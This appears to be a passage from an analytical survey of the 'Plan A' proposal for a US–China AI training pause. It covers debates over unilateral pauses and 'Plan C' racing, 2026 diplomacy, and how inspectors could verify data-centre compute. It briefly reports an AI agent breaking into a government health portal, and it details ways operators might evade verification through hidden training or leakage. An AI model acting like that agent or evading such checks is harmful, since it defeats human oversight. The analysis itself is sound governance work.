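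Larsen links to other proposals, from Yudkowsky's 2023 call in *Time* for a worldwide halt to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He finds some of them promising, but too abstract to compare closely with Plan A. An abstract proposal can fit many futures and can contain contradictions that nobody notices until someone writes it out as a scenario.

### The dispute over Plan C

In autumn 2026, writers who broadly agree that a global pause would be best argued over how to act without one. Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop developing AI even if their competitors won't. Employees who share the concern should quit, including those who work on safety. A country that recognises the danger should ban or heavily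 restrict AI even if others continue. His main objection is that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Alexander uses the letters more broadly in this dispute. His "Plan A" is any plan that works towards a global pause, including Plan S, and his "Plan C" is the best that people can do if the race continues. In his Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as possible. They then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two months or six, and use AIs on the brink of superintelligence to research alignment. They release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before a less careful company catches up. He calls this plan dangerous but says he can't think of a better one if there is no global pause.

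Alexander writes that until about 2023, people concerned about AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but that they have now overcorrected. Plan A needs informed voters and politicians and working inspection technology. Plan C needs careful companies in the lead, with good alignment teams and a willingness to stop. If the most worried people leave those companies, the companies may be less willing to stop when it matters, and Alexander thinks Plan A would gain little or nothing.

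An example shows why the size of the gain matters. Suppose Plan A has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the risk of AI takeover is 7 percent if it happens and 50 percent if it doesn't. The 10 percent is within the authors' range, the 7 percent is Greenblatt's figure, and the 50 percent is only an illustration. Raising Plan A's chance by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.43 points, while lowering the risk without Plan A by one point would lower the overall risk by 0.9 points. A campaign that raised Plan A's chance by one point would therefore do net harm if it also raised the risk without Plan A by more than about half a point.

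Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to improve the odds under both plans, which would leave no harm to weigh against the gain. He argues that people who quit a major AI company and publicly explain why do raise the alarm. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He isn't sure that alignment under Plan C is hopeless, though he respects people who think so.

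The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs and announces the pause, on terms that suit its own teams. Staff keep their jobs and move to alignment and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to do the same, the company resumes training. It would lose some of its lead but keep the people and models that Plan C requires.

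Alexander's preferred alternative is a pause that companies agree on together, but Irving doesn't accept that this is necessarily easier to get. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have done enough, and Irving points out that companies tend not to act on this kind of evidence. His own version has a related weakness, since somebody must decide when the pause has failed to persuade anyone, but a company can begin it without waiting for an agreement.

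Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a moral objection on 28 November. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing to win, because in both cases a company decides that powerful AI is dangerous, that its own people are the good guys, and that it should therefore accelerate. In July he had been fairly sympathetic to *AI 2040*, saying that if superintelligence really were coming by 2030, the plan would be naive but every other option would be more so.

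Vitalik argues against Alexander using one of Alexander's older essays, which distinguishes weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from ones that favour the side that is right, such as logical debate. He groups racing with violence, because a company that is wrong about its own virtue can race just as fast as one that is right. He also thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, but if every developer followed Plan C, every developer would accelerate.

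Plan C differs from open racing at the end, when the leaders are supposed to pause. Until then, outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart, and the people involved might too. The case for Plan C therefore depends heavily on whether the companies would stop with a dangerous rival a few months behind, and *AI 2040* doesn't expect them to. It agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but it won't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship.

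Alexander replied that he had never given up on bargaining. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange it. Pace still finds this position deeply distasteful, but wants the strongest argument to prevail and worries that Alexander's critics could win by sheer numbers instead.

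## The 2029 agreement and the first pause

In *AI 2040*, the new American president proposes in 2029 that the United States and China regulate AI together. China accepts, and the two countries stop all new training until January 2030. This is the pause between governments that Alexander would most like to see. Cotra describes the first version of the deal as a crude stopgap that the countries put together in a rush and then build into a mature system. According to the AI Futures Project, Plan A succeeds in the story "imperfectly and only in the nick of time".

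### The terms of the deal

Neither government trusts the other, so each wants terms that protect it even if the other cheats as much as it can. They try to achieve this by tracking chips, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*.

The two governments start with new chips, because few companies can make them. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China manufacture them. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and they send auditors to the factories to check where the chips go. Alexander considers this the easy part. He writes that something like it already exists, and that the deal would tighten the restrictions and let both countries take part in the audits.

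Alexander says that all of these companies are in the US, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That description seems too simple for Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Taiwan's government would have to let Chinese auditors into TSMC, the island's most important company, and it might see this as a step towards Chinese control. The deal wouldn't work without TSMC, so Taiwan would have more bargaining power than Alexander's phrase suggests.

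Each country also publicly declares the compute it already has, and the other country checks the declaration. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors find most of the remaining chips through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, so the deal has to be safe even if a government secretly uses the other 1.5 percent.

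The owners then move their chips into whitesites, the licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. New chips go there too. The auditors make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. By the end, each government can see what the other is doing with nearly all of its compute.

Several critics called these rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander responds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* with a story he heard about a Washington insider. Whenever the insider suggested an obvious way to regulate something, people from Silicon Valley would insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The comparison with ordinary regulation is fair for chip factories and large data centres, since governments already inspect many industrial sites. It is less reassuring for small clusters of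 chips, which inspectors would have to trace through customer records.

### The pause and the return to training

Inspectors set all of this up during the initial training pause, while existing models keep running. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, suggests that the countries would probably enforce the pause with "inference-only verification", meaning inspectors would check that data centres were running finished models and not training new ones.

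Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so six months is a tight schedule. For inspectors to have the technology by January 2030, engineers would have to start work in 2028, before the president who signs the deal takes office. The AI Futures Project accepts that a delay would make Plan A riskier, slower, more frantic and more expensive, but would still prefer the plan to the alternatives.

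During the pause, the two governments negotiate common rules for the period after it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek then resume training in monitored data centres. They publish their research and stay below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. Each government still regulates its own companies.

During the pause, Chinese companies can't train new models to catch up, so America keeps roughly the same lead. The lead shrinks only after training resumes and American companies publish their methods. China therefore agrees to stay behind for several months in return for a promise of parity, and an American president who wanted to back out would benefit most by doing so just before publication began.

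*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario contains only half a deal. The scenario details how governments would see what happens on each other's chips and how they could destroy each other's compute, but it has almost nothing on how they would decide whether to permit a particular use of that compute. The scenario's own answer, quoted in *Executive summary*, is that if one country dislikes what another is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

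If a Chinese company publishes a training method that American scientists consider dangerous and Beijing disagrees, Washington can complain, offer something in return or threaten to leave the agreement. An informal arrangement like this might be enough for the six-month pause, when the main rule is not to train. It looks weaker afterwards, when both governments must agree to every increase in the ceiling. American and Soviet negotiators dealt with a similar problem by creating a standing commission where each side could raise complaints about the other's compliance. The US and China could add a similar commission without changing the rest of the plan.

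### Other countries

The agreement starts with the US and China. Countries with major AI programmes or a role in supplying chips join later, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Alexander describes the newcomers as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI produces.

Alexander doesn't think other countries' membership is strictly necessary, only a nice gesture, because none of them can do much with AI on its own. But the chip industry gives some of them more influence than that, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on. These governments might ask for a real vote.

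In the scenario, some countries also host the two powers' new data centres. China builds in Canada and the US builds in Mongolia, because each government wants to be able to seize or destroy the other's new compute if the deal collapses. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy.

Canadian voters might still refuse to host a site. Their country would contain some of China's most valuable property. In a crisis, American and Canadian forces would move to seize it while China tried to destroy it. Mongolians would have similar worries, and their country borders only Russia and China. Payments can help with complaints about noise or electricity prices, but it's harder to compensate people for living next to a military target. If one country refused, another might accept, but there are few options because each site has to be exposed to the rival's military.

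### Why China and America might sign

The AI Futures Project assumes unusual wisdom only from America, so it put a lot of effort into making China's decision plausible. It expects Chinese leaders to share many American fears by 2029, including that AI is moving too fast, is disrupting society, and might end in catastrophe. China is also losing the race in the scenario, so an enforced tie would be better for it than the likely result without a deal.

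AI 2040 argues that anyone who worries about losing control of AI should prefer Plan A to the race, as should anyone who worries about concentrated power, unless they expect to hold that power themselves. In the scenario's 2029, the US has better AI than China and much more compute, which lets it increase its lead. Being behind becomes more frightening as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

America's reasons for agreeing are harder to explain, because it gives up a lead. Its officials fear that China would overtake America if America slowed down alone, and a deal with inspections removes that fear. Alexander adds that the gains from advanced AI would be large enough to satisfy everyone, so America could share them and still grow much faster than it does today.

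Friedman thinks this leaves the main bargaining problem unsolved, because inspection can show that each side is keeping its promises but can't make the terms acceptable to both. China would welcome access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, but Washington is likely to reject a deal for those same reasons. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China.

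A rough calculation helps show how much this depends on beliefs about the danger. Leadership in AI counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 for each country, and defeat or an AI takeover as 0. If the deal leaves a 7 percent risk of takeover, which was Greenblatt's estimate for his own best plan, it is worth 0.465 to each country.

Suppose that without a deal, America has an 80 percent chance of winning the race if nobody loses control of AI. If the race has a takeover risk of *p*, it is worth 0.8 × (1 − *p*) to America and 0.2 × (1 − *p*) to China. China prefers the deal at any value of *p*, but America prefers it only if *p* is above about 42 percent. If America's chance of winning were 60 percent, this threshold would fall to 22.5 percent.

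If Alexander is right about the gains, a tie is worth much more than half a victory. If it is worth 0.8 of a victory, and America's chance of winning is again set at 80 percent, America would prefer the deal whenever the race carried more than a 7 percent risk.

All of these numbers except the 7 percent are illustrative, and real leaders would care about many other things. Judging by them, though, Friedman's objection seems strongest when American leaders think the race is fairly safe. If both governments think it is very dangerous, some terms would leave both better off, even if they would struggle to agree on which ones.

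Friedman also objects to what he calls an "awakening" theory of politics. The scenario's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how important superintelligence would be, and will change its mind once it does. Friedman thinks this mistakes a conflict of interests for a lack of understanding. Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still decide that an American proposal was a trick.

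The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to be the plan's strongest American opponents. It predicts that they will argue for a different strategy that lets them keep gaining power. But in 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the US to coordinate with China on slowing AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the two presidents could win a Nobel Peace Prize. Calling for talks, however, is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than publishing its training methods would be.

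### The nuclear and wartime precedents

Kokotajlo compares the agreement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to coordination between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

Plan A offers smaller countries a bargain similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with access to AI in place of nuclear technology. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed it during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers.

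The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works less well for the US and China, the two leaders in AI. The treaty let the US and the Soviet Union keep their arsenals and only vaguely promised eventual disarmament, while Plan A would immediately limit the two strongest countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. The treaty was still useful despite these extra nuclear powers, but a single secret superintelligence might defeat the purpose of Plan A.

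The wartime alliance is a better example of rivals helping each other. America sent the Soviet Union enormous quantities of trucks, aircraft and food, although each government detested the other's political system. They cooperated because Germany threatened both. Misaligned AI could be the shared threat in Plan A, but German armies were already deep inside Soviet territory, whereas leaders still disagree about whether misaligned AI is a serious threat. Even such a close alliance fell far short of total research transparency. America hid its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union, and Soviet spies infiltrated it.

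Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, prefers the example of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on preventing nuclear war because neither wanted one. In remarks that appear in 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, he says the same logic should apply to an AI takeover, which no country wants. That probably holds for agreements to share warnings, but less so for limits on AI development, because a government can fear an AI takeover and still expect to avoid one while winning the race.

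### US–China talks in 2026

The two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2023. According to the same Chinese broadcast, the talks began at a summit in San Francisco that year, and the first official meeting followed in Geneva in May 2024. Later in 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI.

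Officials discussed the subject again in September during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Xi then came to Washington for a summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two sides did agree to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks are specifically about superintelligence.

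A warning channel could be useful. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal while collecting medical data. OpenAI didn't notice until August and told Australia on 10 September, according to the Chinese broadcast. If an agent broke into a Chinese ministry and nobody explained it for three months, it could look like an American attack.

But the channel may not be ready. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said around the start of October that he understood it was already running. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as something the two governments were still establishing, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel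 or what would happen after a warning.

Plan A would require much more than even a working channel, which would let a government report an accident when it chose to. Under Plan A, each government would disclose where its chips are and let foreign auditors monitor how the chips are used.

### What the presidents said

Trump's comments in September fit Friedman's objection closely. On the morning of the main summit meeting, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and refused to slow AI development. He also rejected closer cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

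Trump's tone had changed by November. On the 20th, a day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting is short and adds little, so it isn't clear what the guardrails would be or whether Xi would describe the conversation the same way.

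Neither set of remarks is much evidence about 2029. Trump's term ends that January, and the scenario's president has just won an election dominated by AI. The American half of the premise depends on that election. Chinese policy in 2026 may be a better guide to 2029 than American policy is.

### What Beijing fears

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an unusually direct warning about AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

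According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers think the essay may reflect the journal's own view and not a change in policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. In July, 钟 (Zhong Yan, 2026) had already argued on the same website that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, using the Hugging Face break-in as evidence in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*.

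These articles support the AI Futures Project's claim that Chinese leaders could come to share American fears, but they offer little support for a slowdown. Zhong says the answer is to improve AI's governance while developing it, certainly not to refuse to develop it, and criticizes the American approach for paying too little attention to safety. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control and asks for red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't propose limits on training. Both object to countries putting their own security above everyone else's.

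When American companies ask for a slowdown, many in China suspect their motives. After Anthropic called in June for AI companies to slow or pause frontier development, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before the call, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In September, China's foreign ministry described the American debate as "fear-mongering", and people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews. Plan A's deal is meant to do the opposite by helping Chinese companies catch up. An American government would have to make that offer credible to people who have spent years under American chip restrictions.

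China may also need an enforced tie less than the scenario assumes. Zhou Li (周, 2026) argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among 189 models. Rankings of public models could understate America's lead, because companies may keep better models private, and the AI Futures Project expects America's compute advantage to matter more over time. But if Zhou is right, China would gain less from a tie and America would give up less, which would make the deal easier to sell in Washington but harder in Beijing.

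China's proposal in October to control exports of some of its own AI technology also suggests that officials see Chinese AI as worth protecting, not only as a weaker competitor. The controls would have to let Chinese companies publish their training methods for foreigners to read, as they would under Plan A.

The *Qiushi* essay also conflicts with Plan A on procedure. Qing Yuan criticises small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations, and complains that developing countries have too little say in the rules. Beijing would find it awkward to defend an agreement that two governments negotiate first and others join without a full vote. Qing Yuan also recommends building trust through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, before taking on harder subjects. Plan A would instead begin by establishing the location of nearly every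 AI chip in both countries.

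## How each side would check the other's data centres

The US and Chinese governments each have to show that the declared chips in their whitesites did the permitted work and nothing else. Knowing where every chip is wouldn't be enough to check this, because the same Nvidia server can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to help train a new model the next. A record of the permitted work isn't enough either, because a data centre with spare capacity could also run unrecorded work at the same time.

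Some of this looks feasible already. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), governments can verify, today or in the near future, how much compute there is, where it is and how it is split between training and inference. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches for some agreements, but expects severe political trouble over rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A has an advantage here because most of the hardware it regulates is in very large buildings.

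The checks don't have to be perfect. At the optimistic end of its range, the AI Futures Project thinks governments might leave only 0.1 percent of the world's compute outside the system. An outside reviewer of the plan, who isn't an expert in verification, reasoned from this that inspectors should aim to slow any forbidden training in monitored data centres by a factor of 1,000. All the monitored chips together could then add about as much to a secret project as the hidden chips could, and stricter checks would help little. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of all chips, which is the project's estimate for existing chips, a factor of about 67 would be enough by the same reasoning.

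### Why the checks start with inference

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) contrasts inference-only verification with training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on the total arithmetic in a run. Training verification would let some training continue but is arguably harder to do. Plan A starts with inference-only verification and adds verified training later.

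Inference is easier to check because it comes in small pieces. A model's answer depends on its weights and software, which the operator can fix in advance, and on the prompt. Even a prompt of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) is only about 2 megabytes. Anyone with the same weights, software and prompt should be able to reproduce the answer with little computing.

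Training doesn't divide up like this. A run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, takes in a million times as much text as that prompt. Each step also depends on the data the previous step left in memory, roughly 10 to 20 terabytes for a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A rule that allows only small, self-contained jobs would therefore permit inference, while training would far exceed the limit.

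Training also moves much more data around the building than inference does. Chips sit in cabinets called racks, and after each training step the racks exchange corrections to the model's weights over a very fast internal network. Plan A would have engineers physically remove that network, which most inference can do without. Prompts and answers travel over a separate, ordinary network.

The outside reviewer thinks removing the fast network would achieve little by itself. With ChatGPT's help, the reviewer put the fast network at about 4 terabytes a second per rack and the ordinary one at about 1, so training could move to the ordinary one. Inspectors would also need to cap the ordinary network's speed. A rack serving text probably needs only a few megabytes a second, so the cap could be 10 megabytes a second. When training a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections to the weights,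 at a byte each, is a terabyte. Sending it would take a quarter of a second on the fast network and almost 28 hours under the cap.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates both measures as practical. How much they would slow training is less clear, because researchers are developing training methods that exchange less data, and there is little evidence on how well these work for the largest models. Video is another problem, because a service that generates it sends out far more data than a chatbot. One of Plan A's authors also pointed out, in reply to the reviewer, that AIs controlling computers or robots may need to take in a lot of video. A cap that suits text could make these services unusable.

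### Inspectors, taps and sealed records

Auditors who visit a whitesite can confirm that the fast cables are gone, but they can't see what a chip is calculating. Checking the calculations requires a record of the data that enters and leaves.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster of chips. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash.

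As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes, this lets the operator store the traffic itself, including customers' data and business secrets, while the other country's verifier receives only signed hashes. The verifier can later demand the originals for a random selection of hashes. By then the operator can't swap in more innocent-looking data, because the hashes wouldn't match.

With taps and hashes, each side can build and trust its own digital equipment, so the only parts both need to trust are analog components simple enough to inspect. Another option would be to have the AI chips report what software they are running. Many chips already have security features that can do this, but researchers keep finding ways to break them. Beijing might also worry that Nvidia would help an American operator forge the reports, and Washington might worry the same about Huawei.

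*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by MIRI, develops this idea into a design that engineers could quickly retrofit to existing data centres. Taps in the data centre collect evidence, and separate machines with no connection to any outside network evaluate it.

### One request through the checks

Suppose a customer asks an American chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, and the request goes to a whitesite that Chinese auditors monitor. The tap hashes the incoming prompt and the outgoing answer. The signed hashes go to the Chinese verifier, and the American operator files the prompt and answer with a record of the model and software it used. The customer gets a working formula without noticing the monitoring.

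Later, the verifier picks this request at random. The operator must bring the stored prompt and answer into the secure evaluation room, where a machine hashes them again and compares the results with the hashes from the day of the request. If they match, the machine loads the model that the operator named, runs the prompt through it and checks whether the same answer comes out. It then releases a result in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, perhaps only "match" or "no match", so the Chinese auditors never see the spreadsheet.

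The reviewer objected that this last step shows only that a program produced the recorded output. The program could still be a training program, and no method can correctly classify every possible program. The Plan A author replied that the two governments would keep a list of approved models and inference software, so the machine would only have to check whether the operator's program was on it. That seems to settle the technical question, but it creates administrative work, because companies often change their serving software and each change would need approval from a rival government.

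The rerun also has to give exactly the same answer. Ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee this, because chips round off numbers and small differences in the order of operations can change the result. An auditor would then see mismatches even when nobody had cheated. DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines already use software in production training that always gives the same result, and Thinking Machines puts the loss of speed at 5 percent.

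### How much the inspectors need to replay

Checking a random sample of jobs takes little compute. Suppose the checking machines have 1 percent of the data centre's compute, and each replay takes ten times as much compute as the original job because the machines use different chips. The inspectors can then replay one job in 1,000. A single forbidden job would probably go undetected. With 1,000 forbidden jobs, the chance that none is replayed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, and with 5,000 it is below 1 percent. Since the rules also limit the size of each job, a few thousand jobs add up to very little training.

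This calculation covers jobs that give the wrong output, but not information hidden in traffic that otherwise looks correct. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates recomputation as probably practical, but leaves open whether inspectors could reduce hidden communication to below 1 percent of traffic.

Replaying also exposes secrets, which the reviewer considered a serious weakness. To believe the result, the inspectors have to trust the machine that produces it, but that machine handles an American company's weights and its customers' prompts. Naci Cankaya, who worked on the tap proposal, has separately estimated that physical isolation could limit secret leaks to kilobits per second for less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. At one kilobit per second, copying out a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight would take about 250 years, but a page describing a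 clever training method, at perhaps 16,000 bits, would take 16 seconds.

Isolation therefore protects models much better than it protects ideas. The plan's author replied that this matters less under full Plan A, because companies publish their methods anyway, but accepted that it would be a problem for a less transparent version of the agreement. Customers' conversations are supposed to stay private in any version, so the machine would have to be secure enough to protect them too.

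Daniel Reuter and colleagues have proposed a way for the operator to keep everything on its own machines, with inspectors checking only that each job's input, output and amount of computing were too small for training. The Plan A author found this very promising but wondered how inspectors would know that the operator had used approved weights.

### Wiping a rack

Inspectors could also have each rack's memory erased at regular intervals, after which the operator would reload only approved models. Anything forbidden that got past the other checks couldn't then build up inside a rack for long. When the reviewer asked why this was necessary if the inspectors were already verifying everything that left the rack, the author described it mainly as a second line of defence, since the other checks may let a little through.

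Inspectors need proof of the erasure, because an operator could falsely claim to have wiped a rack. In one method, the operator fills the memory with data that it could supply only by storing it there. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow very little time for the answer.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, ran an initial test of this method. By the reviewer's reading of the results, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, mostly reserve capacity on storage drives. That is slow, and the leftover space could hold the 10 to 20 terabytes of training data for a model like Kimi K3 several times over. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory must be wiped, and calls wiping "maybe impractical". Leaving 100 terabytes unwiped would meet that requirement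 only if the rack had more than a million terabytes of storage.

The time spent wiping is just as much of a problem. Under the 10-megabyte cap, a full set of corrections for a trillion-weight model takes a little over a day to send, so the reviewer wanted wipes at least daily. A rack that alternated a day of work with a day of wiping would lose half its output.

The Plan A author was surprised by the 24 hours and suggested keeping the storage drives outside the racks, which would also deal with the leftover space. By Amodo's figures, wiping what remained in the rack would take about 43 minutes, or 3 percent of a day. The author also suggested that servers under the inspectors' control could pick a rack at random, fill its memory with random data and check that it all came back, which might take only minutes. Moving the drives sounds simpler, but it means redesigning racks that companies have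 already installed.

### Proofs that reveal nothing

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove that an approved model produced a given answer while keeping the model's weights secret, so there would be no need for a trusted machine that reads them. MIRI's design keeps this as a second option in case the technology matures. Plan A considers it too expensive for now.

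The reviewer's experiments seemed to support them. Proving that a very small model had produced a given token took over a million times as long as producing it, but inspectors need proofs only for a random sample. If they ask for one token in a billion, and each proof takes a million times the compute of producing the token, the proofs would use 0.1 percent of the data centre's compute. The author conceded overlooking this, but said experts had warned that each proof would have to cover all the text the model had read, which could multiply the compute needed by another 10,000. The reviewer didn't see why it would. The author also worried that a mistake in a proof system could let someone prove false statements undetected.

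The computation needed has since fallen a long way. On 2 November Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that producing a proof took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof for the same model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, whereas FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single H100. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

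At 95 times the normal compute per token, 0.1 percent of a data centre's compute would be enough to prove about one token in 95,000. That is about 10,000 times as many as in the reviewer's calculation, although the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. FlashProve also includes machine-checked proofs of its main security guarantees, which should reduce the risk of the kind of mistake that worried the Plan A author.

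Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They wouldn't be enough for a treaty by themselves. FlashProve can show that a reply came from an approved model, but not what the other chips in the building were doing at the time. Inspectors would still need taps, speed limits or some other way to account for the rest of the compute.

### What is ready

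Work on the hardware is at an early stage. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is working separately on hashing, wiping and power measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the electric current a chip draws as another source of evidence, including when the inspectors' reference data are incomplete or corrupt. Operators can somewhat influence how much power their chips use, so such measurements are probably better as an extra check than as the main one.

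The complete system exists only as a design. One purpose of the MIRI overview is to find out where researchers disagree about what to build. Larsen writes that work has begun on parts of the equipment for converting data centres to inference-only use, but that more is needed.

The field of AI verification is growing, but it is still small enough that outside opinions of Plan A aren't entirely independent of the plan. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on AI verification in May. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an earlier effort to draw up development plans, in which Cankaya and Dean, who is on the Plan A team, both took part.

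The AI Futures Project estimates that the equipment would take one to two years to develop, which would be quick for something two rival militaries have to accept. The project reportedly puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. These sums are small for the AI industry, so money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. But construction costs don't include the output that a data centre loses to wiping, replays and slower software, which could be the larger expense if Amodo's result doesn't improve.

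The delay matters most during the initial training pause, when existing models are supposed to keep running. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the 1 December survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on. A president who signed before the tools were ready would have to choose between switching off AI that businesses and hospitals depend on and leaving it running with weaker checks. Removing cables and capping network speeds could help in the meantime, because neither needs much new technology.

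Lui thinks inference-only verification is useful but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. Plan A's schedule gives a reason to agree with her, because training resumes after only about six months. From then on, each side also has to confirm that the other's training runs stay below the shared ceiling. Open activity logs at the training sites would help, but inspectors would still need to know that the logs were complete. Some researchers suggest auditing finished models until training verification is ready, but such an audit finds a violation only after the company has built the model.

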